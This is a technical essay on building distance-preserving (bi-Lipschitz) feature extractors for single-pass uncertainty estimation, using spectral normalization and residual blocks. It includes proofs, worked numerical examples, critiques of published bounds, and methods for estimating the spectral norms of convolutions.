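# Bi-Lipschitz feature extractors through spectral normalization and residual architectures

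## Why feature distances need an upper and a lower bound

A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor is a neural network, or most of one, that roughly preserves distances. It maps distant inputs to distant representations and nearby inputs to nearby ones. Such networks mainly interest people who want a classifier to signal when its answer is unreliable, without using much extra computation. The established methods use a lot. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network and compares their answers, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one copy many times with random parts switched off. A network that preserves distances needs only a single pass. It turns the input into a representation, a further layer measures how far that representation is from those of the training examples, and a large distance counts as a warning.

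For this to work, feature distances must be related to distances between the inputs. Ordinary training does not ensure this.

### From an input to an uncertainty score

The feature extractor, written f, is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, for the output layer. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses an extractor with 640 features for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. An ordinary output layer computes one weighted sum of the features per class and converts the sums into probabilities. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the confidence of such a layer depends on how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, not on how far they lie from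 the training data. An input unlike anything in training may therefore get a near-certain label because its features lie far from those boundaries.

Other output layers work with distances. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, predicts from similarity to known examples. The similarity between two feature vectors h and h′ is commonly exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which equals 1 at distance 0, about 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. As the similarity to every training example falls towards zero, the variance of the prediction rises towards its value without any data. A radial-basis output uses the same bell-shaped curve but stores only one reference point per class, the centroid, and takes the distance to the nearest centroid as the uncertainty. A density output fits a probability distribution to the training features, for instance one Gaussian per class, and treats low density as a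 sign that an input is unfamiliar. All of these layers receive only the features, so if f gives two inputs the same features, no output layer can tell them apart.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs should trigger the warning. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, define them as test samples from a distribution substantially different from that of the training data, and note that neural networks tend to make large errors on them. A common test trains a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then shows it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Suppose two familiar images get uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4, and two OOD images get 0.3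 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher uncertainty in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so doubling every uncertainty would not change it.

### Stretch and shrinkage in two dimensions

A map f has Lipschitz constant M if M is the smallest number for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ M‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the many uses of this constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in input. For example, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, 0.5x₂) has M = 3, because it takes the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) from distance 1 to distance 3 and stretches no pair by a larger factor.

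A bi-Lipschitz map has a floor as well:

m‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ M‖x − x′‖, with 0 < m ≤ M.

In the example, the map takes the points (0, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1 apart, to points 0.5 apart. It shrinks no other distance by a larger factor, so the lower constant m is 0.5 and the distortion M/m is 6.

Distortion matters because uncertainty estimates should rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are. Suppose the origin is the only training example, and compare a near point (1, 0) with a far point (0, 5). After the map, their distances from the origin are 3 and 2.5, so the far point looks more familiar than the near one. If the far point were at (0, 7) instead, its feature distance would be 3.5 and the order would be preserved. In general, a bi-Lipschitz map is guaranteed to preserve the order of two distances only when one is more than M/m times the other. Multiplying all features by 1,000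 changes m and M but not this ratio, and a Gaussian process can compensate for the change in scale by adjusting the length scale of its similarity function.

Most layers of a network multiply their input by a matrix W, whose stretch factors are its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) stretches the direction (1, 1) by √8 ≈ 2.83 and the direction (1, −1) by √2 ≈ 1.41. These are its two singular values, and the stretch in every other direction falls between them. The unit vector (1, 0), for instance, maps to (2, −1), which has length 2.24. The largest singular value, here 2.83, is called the spectral norm and is the layer's Lipschitz constant. For a square matrix, the smallest singular value is the lower constant.

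Spectral normalization rescales a layer's weights during training to keep their estimated spectral norm at or below a chosen coefficient c. With c = 0.9, it would multiply the matrix above by 0.9/2.83, reducing its singular values to 0.9 and 0.45. Their ratio stays at 2 because the rescaling multiplies every singular value by the same factor. A singular value of zero would also stay zero, so spectral normalization alone provides an upper bound but no lower bound.

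The lower bound has to come from the architecture. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a learned branch. Suppose the branch sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁, −0.5x₂). This branch is contractive, with Lipschitz constant α = 0.5, and the block sends (x₁, x₂) to (1.5x₁, 0.5x₂). The block halves the second coordinate but does not erase it. Now let the branch send (x₁, x₂) to (0, −x₂), with α = 1. The branch cancels the second coordinate, so the block outputs (x₁, 0) and collapses the plane to a line.

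### Feature collapse

That flattening is an instance of feature collapse, the name van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* to the mapping of OOD inputs onto the features of familiar ones. The standard illustration comes from the 2021 paper of van Amersfoort and colleagues, in which two networks learn to separate two classes of points in the plane, each a round Gaussian blob. The figure shows where each network maps the blobs and a surrounding grid of points that belong to neither class. A star marks one grid point well away from the data. An unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a single line, and the star lands on top of class data. A network with residual connections and spectral normalization bends the grid but keeps the relative distances between its points, and the star stays outside the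 blobs. The example illustrates how collapse happens, but two trained networks with two-dimensional inputs are not enough to establish how often it happens in image models.

Other networks can produce the same line, because a classifier needs only the coordinate along which two blobs differ to tell them apart, and its loss does not increase if f discards the other. In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, where the label is the sign of x₁ apart from occasional noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it gives the same answer for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), although 1,000 lies hundreds of standard deviations outside anything in training.

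In some models the training objective favours collapse. Deep kernel learning trains a Gaussian process and its feature extractor together, and the objective includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity k, that determinant is 1 − k². It is about 0.63 when their features are at distance 1. If the extractor moves them together until k = 0.99, the determinant drops to 0.02 and the objective improves. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that this improvement has no limit when the model can also learn a noise level near zero, and that only the network's finite capacity stops it in practice. Collapse may explain why one deep-kernel model they report scored an AUROC of 0.498, which is chance level, at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The same model classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so high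 accuracy does not rule out this failure. With a spectrally normalized residual extractor the AUROC was 0.959, but the constraint may not account for the whole difference, because the first model used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the second used a Wide ResNet.

### What each bound is for

The lower bound makes the extractor sensitive to its input by requiring the features to change by at least m times as much as the input does. This rules out collapse by definition, but it also prevents the extractor from ignoring irrelevant changes. In the example with the point (1, 1000), if x₂ is a medical reading, a doctor would want the unusual value flagged. If x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier should discard it, and having to represent it may make classification harder. We cannot tell from the training data which case holds, and van Amersfoort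 and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity can conflict with accuracy.

The upper bound gives smoothness. Liu and colleagues want it so that the features don't react too strongly to meaningless changes, such as slight random pixel noise. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) adds that features without this bound can generalize poorly to new examples of the familiar classes.

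Neither bound is enough by itself. A constant map satisfies every upper bound, yet it collapses all inputs to a single point. Partial collapse is just as harmful, and an upper bound allows it too. The map from (x₁, x₂) to x₁ has Lipschitz constant 1 but erases every difference in x₂. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, also has constant 1, and applied to both coordinates it sends (−1, −1) and (−5, −2) to (0, 0).

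A lower bound without an upper one fails in the opposite way. Consider the map that sends each coordinate x to x + x³. It never shrinks a distance, so m = 1 works as a lower bound, but no finite M exists. The points 0 and 0.1 end up about 0.1 apart, while 10 and 10.1 end up 30.4 apart. A finite but very large M is hardly better. If a map multiplies x₂ by 1,000 and leaves x₁ alone, noise of size 0.01 in x₂ moves the features by 10, which is further than a real difference of 5 in x₁ moves them. A familiar photograph with slight noise would then seem more unusual than a truly unfamiliar one.

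### Four methods and the argument they share

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification; van Amersfoort et al., 2020) combines a radial-basis output with a two-sided gradient penalty, a loss term that grows as the input-gradient norm moves above or below a target value. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process; Liu et al.) applies spectral normalization to a residual network and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation; van Amersfoort et al., 2021) also puts a Gaussian process on a spectrally normalized residual network, but approximates the Gaussian process with a small set of learned reference points. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty; Mukhoti et al.) trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization and residual connections, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class.

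SNGP, DUE and DDU rest on the same four-premise argument, which *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sets out and then criticizes.

1. Spectral normalization makes every branch contractive. If each layer in a branch has a spectral norm below 1, and the activation functions between the layers do not expand distances, then α is below 1.
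2. A contractive branch gives its block a lower bound. The block x + g(x) shrinks no distance by more than the factor 1 − α, and stretches none by more than 1 + α.
3. The bounds multiply through the network. With n blocks in a row, m is at least (1 − α)ⁿ and M is at most (1 + α)ⁿ.
4. Because the features keep the distances between inputs, feature distance is a usable measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

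The first two premises come from *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2019), a paper about networks that can be run backwards, not about uncertainty. The second has a short proof. The third gives limits that a network may not reach. Two copies of the block that sends (x₁, x₂) to (1.5x₁, 0.5x₂) reach the limits for α = 0.5, with stretch factors of 2.25 and 0.25. If the second block instead swaps the two factors, the pair multiplies every distance by 0.75 and so leaves relative distances unchanged.

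In 2021, Smith and colleagues showed that no network with fewer features than input dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. They also noted that most practitioners set the spectral normalization coefficient above 1, where the first premise of the chain of reasoning no longer holds. Researchers still treat the chain as settled. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression*, a 2026 paper, assumes that spectral normalization makes the network bi-Lipschitz and cites SNGP for support.

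Unlike the others, the fourth premise concerns the data as much as the network. Liu and colleagues state their theory for a "suitable" distance between inputs, one that reflects differences in meaning. For two sentences, this distance would depend on how similar their meanings are rather than how many words differ. A spectral norm, however, controls the Euclidean distance between arrays of numbers. The two distances may coincide for points in a plane, but shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change its array a great deal without changing its meaning.

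## The lower bound for a residual block with a contractive branch

The second premise of the argument behind SNGP, DUE and DDU is that a residual block with a contractive branch cannot shrink the distance between two inputs below a fixed fraction of its original length. If two inputs are 10 apart and the branch has Lipschitz constant α = 0.3, the branch outputs differ by at most 3. The block adds each branch output to its input, so the results are at least 7 apart, which happens when a difference of 3 points against the original one. They are at most 13 apart, which happens when it points the same way.

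The general proof is hardly longer. Write B(x) = x + g(x) for the block. For any inputs x and x′,

B(x) − B(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)).

By the triangle inequality, a sum of two vectors is at most as long as their lengths added together. The second vector here has length at most α‖x − x′‖, so

‖B(x) − B(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

The reverse triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≥ ‖a‖ − ‖b‖, gives the other side:

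‖B(x) − B(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖.

If α is below 1, the factor 1 − α is positive and the block is bi-Lipschitz.

The proof doesn't require g to be linear or even differentiable. The block must have as many outputs as inputs, since otherwise x + g(x) is undefined, and α must be defined with the same norm that measures the inputs and branch outputs. Liu and colleagues state the result for any suitable distance between inputs, but their proof measures x − x′ with a norm, so it doesn't cover a distance in meaning that can't be written as a norm of x − x′.

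Papers on uncertainty credit this result to two sources. Smith and colleagues cite Behrmann and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues adapt a proof from *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (Bartlett, Evans and Long, 2018), which came some months earlier. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to know which functions a deep stack of nearly unchanged layers can represent, and whether training such a stack can get stuck. Behrmann and colleagues wanted to run a network backwards, so they stated the lower bound as a limit on how much the inverse can stretch distances: at most 1/(1 − α), or a factor of 10 when α = 0.9.

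### Running a block backwards

The lower bound implies that two different inputs never share an output. It doesn't tell us how to find the input that produced a given output y, or whether one exists. For this, Behrmann and colleagues rewrite y = x + g(x) as x = y − g(x) and solve it by repeated guessing. The first guess is y itself, and each further guess comes from inserting the last one on the right-hand side:

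x⁰ = y, xᵏ⁺¹ = y − g(xᵏ).

Suppose g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3. The guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625 and so on. They approach the correct answer, 2, and the error halves at every step. In general, each step multiplies the error by at most α, because any two guesses lead to next guesses that are at most α times as far apart. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a sequence converges to the only solution. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) notes that the starting point can be arbitrary and that any p-norm will do. To invert a whole network, one inverts the blocks in order from last to first.

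The branch is a contraction, but the whole block need not be. The block in the example stretches every distance by a factor of 1.5, so Luo and colleagues are speaking loosely when they describe the residual networks themselves as contraction maps.

Behrmann and colleagues bound the error after k steps by αᵏ/(1 − α) times the distance between the first two guesses. Reducing that factor below 0.01 takes 8 steps for α = 0.5 and 66 for α = 0.9. Their trained networks needed fewer steps, and 5 to 20 per block were enough to recover CIFAR-10 images from their features with no visible error. When they removed the constraint from the same architecture, reconstruction failed completely even with 100 steps.

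### Many blocks in a row

The third premise follows by applying the bound repeatedly. If the first block leaves two points at least (1 − α) times their original distance apart, the second leaves them at least (1 − α) times that new distance apart. After n blocks,

(1 − α)ⁿ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ‖x − x′‖.

If all n blocks have the same constant α, the distortion M/m is at most ((1 + α)/(1 − α))ⁿ. If the constants differ, the lower bound is the product of the factors 1 − α₁, 1 − α₂ and so on.

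These limits are the best possible given only α and n, because copies of the earlier example block reach them for any α, not only 0.5. If every branch sends (x₁, x₂) to (αx₁, −αx₂), each block multiplies the first coordinate by 1 + α and the second by 1 − α. The table shows how these factors compound as blocks are added.

| α | First coordinate, 4 blocks | Second coordinate, 4 blocks | Distortion, 4 blocks | Distortion, 12 blocks |
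|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.46 | × 0.656 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | × 5.06 | × 0.0625 | 81 | 531,441 |
| 0.9 | × 13.03 | × 0.0001 | 130,321 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

With α = 0.9 and only four blocks, the network satisfies both premises but nearly collapses the plane to a line. Two inputs that are 100 apart in the second coordinate have features only 0.01 apart, with a Gaussian-process similarity of 0.99995. If the inputs instead differ by 1 in the first coordinate, their features are 13.03 apart and the similarity is about 10⁻³⁷. A different length scale would change both similarities, but the pair that is farther apart in the input would still have the more similar features. In the earlier example where only x₁ determines the label, the anomalous reading of 1,000 in x₂ would reach the output layer as 0.1, well inside the normal range. Training could well produce such a network, because stretching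 the coordinate that determines the label can help a classifier.

The guarantee is even weaker for deep image networks. Behrmann and colleagues use branches with three convolutional layers and, in one setting, cap each layer's spectral norm at 0.9, so α ≤ 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. They give the depth of their CIFAR networks as 54 blocks in one place and 39 in another. Even with 39 blocks, and counting only the residual blocks, the guaranteed lower constant is about 8 × 10⁻²³ and the upper constant is about 2 × 10⁹.

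I would not conclude that the trained networks distort distances this badly.

To reach the worst case, 39 blocks would all have to shrink the same direction by the full amount. The reconstructions are also evidence against it. If some direction had shrunk by a factor of 10²², inverting the network would have magnified ordinary rounding errors by the same factor and made the photographs unrecognizable. The actual shrinkage around those photographs must have been far milder, but the premises do not explain why.

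A useful guarantee requires α to fall as the network gets deeper. Guaranteeing a distortion of at most 10 requires α to be no more than about 0.28 with 4 blocks, 0.096 with 12 and 0.021 with 54. Setting α = 1/n, where n is the number of blocks, keeps the bound on distortion near e² ≈ 7.4 for deep networks.

### Two errors in published versions of the bound

In the SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues state the composed bound for 0 < α ≤ 1 and conclude that the network preserves distances. But at α = 1 the lower constant is (1 − 1)ⁿ = 0, and their definition of distance preservation requires a positive constant. The earlier block that collapsed the plane to a line is an example with α = 1. Their proof in the appendix assumes α < 1, so only the statement is wrong, and replacing ≤ with < corrects it.

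The boundary case can also fail without outright cancellation. Let g(x) = −tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero and a smaller slope everywhere else. The block x − tanh(x) is strictly increasing and reaches every real number, so it is invertible. Yet it maps 0 and 0.1 to points only 0.00033 apart, and it shrinks pairs closer to zero by even larger factors. Because no positive m works for all pairs, invertibility alone is too weak for uncertainty estimation.

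The other error is in the appendix of Smith and colleagues, which gives the lower constant of a block as 1/(1 + α) and attributes it to Behrmann and colleagues, who in fact prove 1 − α. The larger value is wrong because the block with branch g(x) = −αx and α = 0.5 halves every distance, whereas 1/(1 + α) is two thirds. The ratio between the two values grows with α and with depth. For four blocks with α = 0.9, the incorrect formula gives a lower constant of 0.077 instead of 0.0001, and a maximum distortion of 170 instead of 130,321. The main results of Smith and colleagues still hold, because they require only that a positive lower constant exists. But anyone who used the formula to choose α for a real network would badly underestimate the possible distortion.

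### Contraction is sufficient but not necessary

The branch g(x) = 10x is far from contractive, but its block computes 11x, which scales all distances equally and has a distortion of 1. The branch g(x) = −2x has α = 2, and its block computes −x, which leaves every distance unchanged. In one dimension, a differentiable block loses its lower bound only if its slope, 1 + g′(x), gets arbitrarily close to zero. A contractive branch keeps g′ between −α and α, which prevents this but also excludes many slopes that would preserve the lower bound.

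Another example is a block that rotates the plane by 90 degrees, which preserves distances exactly although its branch has a Lipschitz constant of √2 ≈ 1.41. A block with a contractive branch can't rotate the plane by 60 degrees or more, so a 90-degree rotation takes at least two such blocks.

The inverse of a block with a contractive branch may not have a contractive branch itself. Bartlett and colleagues show that the inverse is the identity plus a branch whose Lipschitz constant is at most α/(1 − α). For α = 0.9 this bound is 9, and the block x − 0.9x = 0.1x reaches it, since its inverse is 10x = x + 9x. *Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* (2023) shows that the inverse can be written as a scaled block whose branch has a constant of at most α. With α = 0.5 in one dimension, for instance, the slopes of the inverse lie between 2/3 and 2. Multiplying the inverse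 by 0.75 brings them back to between 0.5 and 1.5, the range of the original block.

Trained networks can also be invertible without the constraint. Behrmann and colleagues found that their unconstrained network was invertible after training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not after training on CIFAR-10. They concluded that invertibility without the constraint is unlikely and hard to predict. The constraint removes the need to check for invertibility, but it also rules out some networks that would have been invertible anyway. Some architectures guarantee a lower bound without contraction.

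### Maps that contractive blocks cannot represent

A single contractive block cannot double distances, because that would require α = 1. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, point out that two blocks can, if each adds (√2 − 1)x to its input. In general, n blocks stretch distances by a factor of less than 2ⁿ, and *Implicit Normalizing Flows* (2021) objects that networks may have to be undesirably deep just to represent a steep function. Stretching a distance by a factor of 1,000 takes at least 11 blocks with α = 0.9 and 73 with α = 0.1. Shrinking one to a thousandth can take only three blocks with α = 0.9, so the constraint limits expansion more than it limits the near-collapse it is supposed to prevent.

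In one dimension, no stack of residual blocks with contractive branches can represent the map from x to −x, however deep the stack is. If x > x′, the branch outputs differ by less than x − x′, so the block preserves the order of the two points. Each block is therefore an increasing function, and so is any stack of them, while −x is decreasing. A stack can't approximate −x closely either, because any increasing function must differ from −x by at least 1 at either −1 or 1, which is no better than the constant function 0.

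Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for neural ODEs, which move points continuously instead of through a sequence of blocks. To get from 1 to −1, a point would have to cross the path of the point that starts and ends at 0, and such paths never meet. An ordinary residual block avoids this problem because it moves each point in a single step. With g(x) = −2x, for example, the block outputs x + g(x) = −x. A contractive branch rules out this choice of g because its Lipschitz constant must be below 1.

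In higher dimensions the obstacle is orientation, the property that distinguishes a shape from its mirror image. Behrmann and colleagues show that the matrix of derivatives of a contractive block always has a positive determinant. The determinant for a stack of these blocks is the product of the blocks' determinants, so it is also positive, and no stack can represent the reflection from (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, x₂), whose determinant is −1. A stack can reverse both coordinates, because that is a rotation by 180 degrees. Four blocks can produce it by each turning the plane 45 degrees, with α ≈ 0.77.

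Adding a dimension avoids the one-dimensional limit. Appending a zero to the input x allows a 180-degree rotation, which takes (x, 0) to (−x, 0). Zhang and colleagues prove that doubling the number of dimensions in this way lets a neural ODE represent any continuous invertible map with a continuous inverse, and they give a similar result for contractive residual networks. Appending zeros adds no distortion because it leaves all distances between inputs unchanged. Behrmann and colleagues pad their images from 3 channels to 16 and report that CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about 2% without the padding, though the extra width may have helped for other reasons.

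Orientation hardly matters for uncertainty estimation. A set of features and its mirror image have the same pairwise distances, so an output layer that uses only distances cannot distinguish them. The restriction is more serious when one class fills a disc and another forms a ring around it. No continuous invertible map of the plane can move the disc out of the ring, so a linear output layer cannot separate the classes. A third coordinate lets the network lift the disc out. Zhang and colleagues prove that a neural ODE with one extra dimension and a final linear layer can approximate any continuous real-valued function of the inputs, and they prove a similar result for contractive residual networks.

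Orientation is also the only obstacle for a large class of maps. Bartlett and colleagues prove that n blocks can exactly represent any smooth map on a bounded region that has a Lipschitz inverse and preserves orientation. The branches' Lipschitz constants shrink roughly as (log n)/n. In the main case of the proof, the map h fixes the origin and has the identity as its derivative there, so it looks almost like the identity when strongly magnified around the origin. They start from h(ax)/a with a tiny a, and each block takes a small step towards a = 1, which gives h itself. The theorem allows each block to be any suitable function, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find these blocks.

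It also means that small branches alone do not prevent near-collapse. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.000001x₂) meets every condition of the theorem, so a sufficiently deep stack of layers that each barely change their input can represent it. Ruling out this map requires a limit on the product of the factors across all layers.

In *Universal Approximation of Residual Flows in Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2021) call contractive blocks "a very restricted function class" but prove that, under certain assumptions, stacks of them can turn one distribution into a close approximation of another. They measure closeness by maximum mean discrepancy, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. However, different maps can produce the same distribution. For instance, both x and −x turn a standard Gaussian into a standard Gaussian, so a network can match the distribution without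 being able to represent both maps. A feature extractor has to put each individual input in the right place, and their result does not show that contractive blocks can do that.

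## How spectral normalization caps a layer's stretch

The argument's first premise is that spectral normalization makes every branch contractive by capping the spectral norms of its layers. This premise is about the layers' true norms, but training uses estimates.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) groups methods for limiting a network's Lipschitz constant by what they act on, such as weights, gradients or activation functions. Spectral normalization acts on weights, which suits uncertainty estimation because a limit on the weights applies to every input, including those far from the training data.

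### Estimating the largest singular value

A full singular value decomposition gives the exact norm of a matrix, but it is expensive to run on every layer at every training step. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, use power iteration instead. They wanted to stabilize the training of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Power iteration sends a vector through the matrix and back again, which turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, write it as follows:

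1. Choose a random vector x.
2. Replace x with WᵀWx, and do this n times.
3. Take ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ as the estimate of the spectral norm.

Let W = diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and start with x = (1, 1)/√2. Before any rounds (n = 0), the estimate is √5 ≈ 2.236. Each round multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 1, before rescaling. After one round, x points along (9, 1) and the estimate is 2.984. After two, x points along (81, 1) and the estimate is 3.000.

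The estimate can never exceed the true spectral norm, because that norm is the largest value ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ can take. If the estimate is too low, the rescaling shrinks the weights too little. For example, capping W at c = 0.9 using the first estimate multiplies W by 0.9/2.236, which makes the true norm 1.21. A branch consisting of this layer alone is then not contractive, so the proof of the lower bound no longer applies to it. With the second estimate, the true norm would be 0.905. In general, a cap of 0.9 keeps the true norm below 1 only if the estimate is more than 90% of the true value.

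Miyato and colleagues order the steps slightly differently and get a first estimate of 2.864 from the same starting vector. Using that estimate to cap the norm at 0.9 leaves a true norm of 0.94, so the layer is still contractive.

The largest singular value is harder to estimate for larger matrices. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, of which one is 3 and the rest are 1, and the starting vector has an equal share in every singular direction. The estimates after 0, 1 and 2 power iterations are 1.04, 2.14 and 2.98. Using the first estimate to cap the spectral norm at 0.9 would leave a true norm of 2.6.

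Reusing the vector across training steps usually closes this gap. Miyato and colleagues run one round per training step, starting from the vector the previous step produced. The optimizer changes W only slightly at each step, so the rounds add up almost as if W had stayed fixed. The vector also doesn't have to be very accurate. For diag(3, 1), the estimate stays above 90% of the true norm as long as the vector is within about 27 degrees of the most stretched direction.

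Miyato and colleagues tracked the norms of seven convolutional layers during training on CIFAR-10. Most stayed within 0.05 of the target of 1. Two layers were off by more than 0.1 at the start and settled later. An error of that size hardly matters in a discriminator, but in a residual branch capped at 0.9 it could push a layer's norm above 1.

Behrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is not guaranteed to hold if the norm is underestimated. According to *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020), they still found that their trained networks met the constraint. Liu and colleagues also estimate the norm by power iteration, but they present c as a strict upper bound on the norm.

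### Capping a norm or fixing it

Miyato and colleagues always divide W by its estimated norm, so every layer ends up with a norm of about 1. SNGP rescales only when the estimate λ exceeds c:

W ← c·W/λ if λ > c; otherwise W stays as it is.

The two rules treat small weights differently. Dividing diag(0.5, 0.2) by its norm enlarges it to diag(1, 0.4), while the SNGP rule with c = 0.9 leaves it unchanged. A norm of 1 is too large for a residual branch because it makes the guaranteed lower constant 1 − α zero. Multiplying by 0.9 after the division would fix this, but it would force every layer to have a norm of 0.9. The SNGP rule allows smaller norms, which deep networks need for the guarantee to be useful. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) uses the same rule, written as W/max(1, λ/c), and reports faster supervised training than with a fixed norm.

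Implementations also differ in when they rescale the weights. Some overwrite the weights after each optimizer step. Miyato and colleagues instead store the original weights and use the rescaled ones only to compute the network's output. The gradient then passes through the rescaling, which adds a term that can counteract further growth in the direction the layer stretches most. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) also rescales just before each convolution, so that the optimizer's steps do not conflict with the constraint.

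Both rules scale all singular values by the same factor, so with c = 0.9, diag(3, 1) becomes diag(0.9, 0.3). The method in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) reduces only the singular values above the cap, which would turn diag(3, 1) into diag(0.9, 0.9). It doesn't raise small singular values either, so any direction that the layer maps to zero still maps to zero.

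Miyato and colleagues consider it an advantage that spectral normalization leaves the smaller singular values free. Weight normalization fixes the sum of the squared singular values, so a layer can stretch one direction more only by stretching the others less, which encourages it to rely on few features. Spectral normalization removes this trade-off, but it doesn't require a layer to use many features.

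Small singular values in a residual block's branch don't make the block erase any part of the input, because the skip connection adds the unchanged input to the branch's output. For example, diag(0.9, 0) erases the second coordinate when used as an ordinary layer, but using it as the branch of a residual block gives diag(1.9, 1), which erases neither coordinate. The cap keeps the branch too weak to cancel the input that the skip connection adds.

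### The norm of a convolution

Most layers in an image network are convolutions. A 3×3 convolution computes each output pixel from a patch of nine input pixels, using the same weights, called its kernel, at every position. For a 32×32 image with 64 channels, the kernel has 36,864 weights, but the matrix for the whole operation has more than four billion entries. Miyato and colleagues therefore rearrange the kernel into a smaller matrix, here 64 by 576, and estimate its norm instead.

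The small matrix describes what happens to a single patch and does not account for the overlap between patches. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) adds up three neighbouring pixels. Rearranged, it is a single row with norm √3 ≈ 1.73. But if the pixels form a ring, so that there are no edges, and every pixel has the value 1, then every output is 3, so the operation's norm is 3. Capping the row's norm at 0.9 therefore leaves the operation's norm at 1.56.

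For a 3×3 kernel of ones, the rearranged norm is 3 and the true norm is 9, so the same cap leaves a true norm of 2.7. A ratio of 3 is the largest possible for this kernel size, because each pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so the patches together, as a vector, are at most √9 = 3 times as long as the image. The rearranged norm is never larger than the true one, so any error makes the cap too weak. Miyato and colleagues mention that the two norms differ only by a bounded factor. In a discriminator, this factor only changes the Lipschitz constant, but in a residual branch it can determine whether α is below 1. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen single-filter kernels and found that they differed greatly every time.

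Their own method avoids both the rearrangement and the giant matrix because power iteration needs only the products Wx and Wᵀx. An ordinary convolution computes the first, and a transposed convolution, which networks already use in backpropagation, computes the second. Computing the products this way also accounts for padding and the step size between patches. For the kernel (1, 1, 1) on a ring of six pixels, starting from one bright pixel, the estimates are 1.73, 2.74 and 2.94. The first estimate happens to equal the rearranged norm, and the later ones approach 3.

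DUE uses this method as implemented by Behrmann and colleagues. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe power iteration as exact for dense layers and 1×1 convolutions, and say that the approximation for larger kernels "lower bounds the exact method". A lower bound on the norm cannot guarantee the cap, because the true norm may be larger than the estimate. Their contrast with dense layers is also slightly overstated, because a finite number of rounds of power iteration can underestimate a dense layer's norm too.

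### Exact norms and upper bounds

Sedghi and colleagues compute all singular values of a convolution exactly by assuming that the image wraps around at its edges. Under this assumption, the Fourier transform splits the convolution into frequencies that do not mix. Each frequency has its own small matrix, with one row and one column per channel, and the singular values of all these matrices together are those of the layer. For the kernel (1, 1, 1) on six pixels, the singular values are 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The zeros mean that the layer erases some patterns, such as (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0).

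For 64 channels and a 32×32 image, their formulas give roughly a million times fewer operations than decomposing the full matrix, ignoring constant factors. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) uses local Fourier analysis to compute all the singular values and, if needed, the corresponding directions.

Real networks usually surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it. With zero padding, the norm in the six-pixel example is 2.80, so the wrap-around value of 3 is slightly too high, and a cap based on it would be safe. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the wrap-around values to fit ordinary convolutions more closely.

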